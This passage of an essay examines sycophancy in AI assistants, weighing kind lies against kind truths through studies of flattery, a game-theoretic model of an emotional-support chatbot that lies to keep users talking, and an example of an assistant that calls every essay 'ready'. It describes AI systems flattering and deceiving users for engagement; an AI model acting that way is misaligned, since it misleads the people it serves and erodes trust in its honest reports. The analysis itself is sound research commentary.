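After the conversation, Smith and colleagues revealed the assistant's hidden aim to everyone, a step the banner experiment lacked. They then asked again about the assistant's advice and about whether AI assistants in general are honest and have users' interests at heart. A test of kind lies could use the same procedure with an assistant that had told some people a comforting falsehood and others a gentle truth.

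### Whose interests the comfort serves

Without such a test, applying Levine and Schweitzer's findings to assistants involves some guesswork. Their participants trusted a kind liar because they could see from the payoffs that he had helped someone, sometimes at his own expense. An assistant gives up nothing when it flatters a user, and its developer gains if the user comes back. Many of the Reddit users thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people using it. They may have been wrong, but their belief about the motive would affect their trust either way.

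On that interpretation, false comfort from an assistant is at best a mutually beneficial lie. Such lies still earned trust in Levine and Schweitzer's Study 2. But a user can't see who benefits from an assistant's lie, because flattery meant to keep her talking sounds much like flattery meant to cheer her up.

A chatbot designed only to keep people talking wouldn't always comfort them. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) gives a mathematical model of an emotional-support chatbot that sometimes tells people who are fine that they need support. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of needing support, and will keep talking only if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. The chatbot's best strategy is to tell her she needs support whenever she does, and about 43% of the time when she doesn't. Hearing this raises her estimate to exactly 50%, so she keeps talking.

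Pahuja and colleagues conclude that, on average, the lies leave the user no worse off than if the chatbot had told her nothing. In this example, she makes the right choice about whether to continue 70% of the time either way. A truthful chatbot would have led her to the right choice every time, so the lies deprived her of all the benefit she could have gained from its advice. The researchers mention that she might lose trust if she discovered the pattern, but they don't include this in their model.

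### An assistant that calls every essay ready

Suppose that students show their essays to an assistant before submitting them, and it tells every student that her essay is ready, though only half are. A student who submits an essay that isn't ready loses 10 marks. An evening's revision would fix it, but she would give up 3 marks to have the evening free.

| Assistant | What students do | Average loss |
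|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | Revise only the essays that need it | 1.5 marks |
| Calls every essay ready, and students believe it | Submit everything | 5 marks |
| Calls every essay ready, and students know that it does | Revise everything | 3 marks |

Students are better off once they discover that the assistant calls weak essays "ready", because they stop submitting weak essays. But they still do worse than with a truthful assistant. The formula for discounting praise implies that "ready" now gives them no information, so students with good essays revise them needlessly.

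When a teacher flatters her class, perhaps 30 students learn to ignore her praise. One AI model may answer millions of people, and many of them can learn from a single news report that it gives false praise. If a million students used this assistant and all of them learned this, half a million would spend an evening improving an essay that was already good enough, including students the assistant had never told anything false.

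An experiment on vehicle displays suggests that people do react this way. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) tested an external human-machine interface, a display that a vehicle uses to communicate with people outside it. Telling participants that the display might deceive them for good reasons lowered their trust, whether or not it actually deceived them. Extending this result to essay feedback is an inference, but in both cases an honest message seems to have lost credibility because a dishonest one was possible.

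Many students would never hear about an assistant's reputation for flattery and would keep submitting weak essays. An update could also make the assistant honest overnight, while students who knew its reputation went on ignoring its praise. But students can test an assistant more easily than a colleague. Some of the Reddit users gave ChatGPT business ideas they knew were bad to see whether it would object. A student could do the same with an essay she knows is poor, without offending anyone.

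A developer should have more reason than Bok's doctor to worry about credibility, because it sets the policy for every conversation its model has and bears much of the harm if people stop believing the model. But Cheng and colleagues point out that developers optimize models for users' immediate satisfaction. A student asked to rate the reply "your essay is ready" will probably do so before she gets her mark, while she still believes it. Training on ratings like hers would repeat the mistake of Kőszegi's doctor, who takes the patient's interpretation for granted. This comparison is also an inference, since Kőszegi models one expert who knows what he is doing.

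### What developers ask of users

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, OpenAI says it trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic, which makes Claude, wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. Neither aim requires telling users falsehoods, but the experiment on warmth suggests that changing a model's manner can affect its accuracy.

Both companies also advise users on how to avoid flattery. According to Noshin and colleagues, OpenAI recommends changing ChatGPT's personality settings or giving it standing instructions. Anthropic suggests asking in neutral language, requesting accuracy, rephrasing the question, starting a new conversation, checking other sources and talking to someone you trust. It also lists signs that flattery is likely, such as when a user asks for validation or has an emotional stake in the answer.

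The advice is sensible, but only someone who already suspects flattery is likely to follow it. A student who believes her essay is ready has no reason to rephrase the question. Upset users may be the least likely to check, and the warm models made the most errors when answering them.

### Comforting people without saying anything false

An assistant could instead tell the student a kind truth, for example that her argument is clear, that the second section needs evidence, and that she has time to find some before the deadline.

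Cheng and colleagues' first experiment offers some support for treating an assistant's tone separately from what it says. Whether a response endorsed people's conduct affected whether they thought they were in the right, but a warm, human-like tone had no detectable effect compared with a neutral one. An assistant could therefore sound friendly without misleading anyone about a quarrel. Warmth also didn't make flattery more convincing, and it reduced the gain in moral trust that flattery produced. People may have found praise less sincere when it came with a friendly manner, as customers do with an overdone smile.

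Such an assistant may be hard to build. GPT-4o was told to keep the facts the same when it made the training answers warmer, but the models trained on those answers still became less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, though they leave open whether either would work. In the warning-label study, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues propose that assistants ask questions that help people think through a conflict before taking a side.

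An assistant can also mislead users by being tactful. If it praises the introduction of a student's essay but doesn't mention that the second section is weak, the student may think the essay is ready, since people often read a neutral response as agreement. To avoid deceiving her, the assistant would have to mention the problem, however kindly.

Sometimes an assistant has no comforting truth to tell. If a student has already submitted a bad essay and asks whether it was good, honesty can no longer improve her mark. Many people would think well of a friend who lied to her then, but the friend would be lying once, to someone he knew. An assistant that did the same would be following a policy of lying to students in her position, and any student who learned of the policy would have reason to doubt the assistant's reassurance even when the essay she had submitted was good.

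### Letting users ask for gentleness or pretence

Noshin and colleagues oppose removing sycophancy entirely. They argue for affirmation that depends on the context and an assistant that asks new users how they would like it to respond. Some users already tell ChatGPT how to respond. One had told it to challenge faulty reasoning and correct factual errors gently, and another had given it notes from counselling sessions and asked it to respond as the therapist would.

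Asking users what they want has an advantage over guessing. Lupoli and colleagues found that people resented lies told by someone who had assumed what they wanted, and an assistant has less to assume when a user has asked for encouragement. If she asks it to play a proud grandmother who loves everything she writes, the assistant's praise isn't a lie, because it isn't meant to mislead her.

Separate settings could also limit the damage to the assistant's credibility. If it flattered only students who had chosen encouragement, the others could still believe it when it said an essay was ready. This would work only if students trusted the honest setting to be honest. The warm models' mistakes on plain questions also suggest that a gentle setting might affect more than compliments. None of these studies tested whether users would believe an assistant in one setting after it had flattered them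 in another.

One objection to relying on the user's consent is that validation may harm the people who most want it. One Reddit user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request, although reading them made the anxiety worse. An assistant could stay truthful about health and safety whatever the user has asked for, but it would have to recognize when a request for comfort had become a question about symptoms.

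The second objection is that knowing about flattery doesn't seem to cancel its effects. People who saw the warning banner were not clearly less influenced than people who didn't, so someone who knowingly asks for support after an argument may still come away too sure that she was right. That could also hurt the friend she owes an apology, who never agreed to the flattery.
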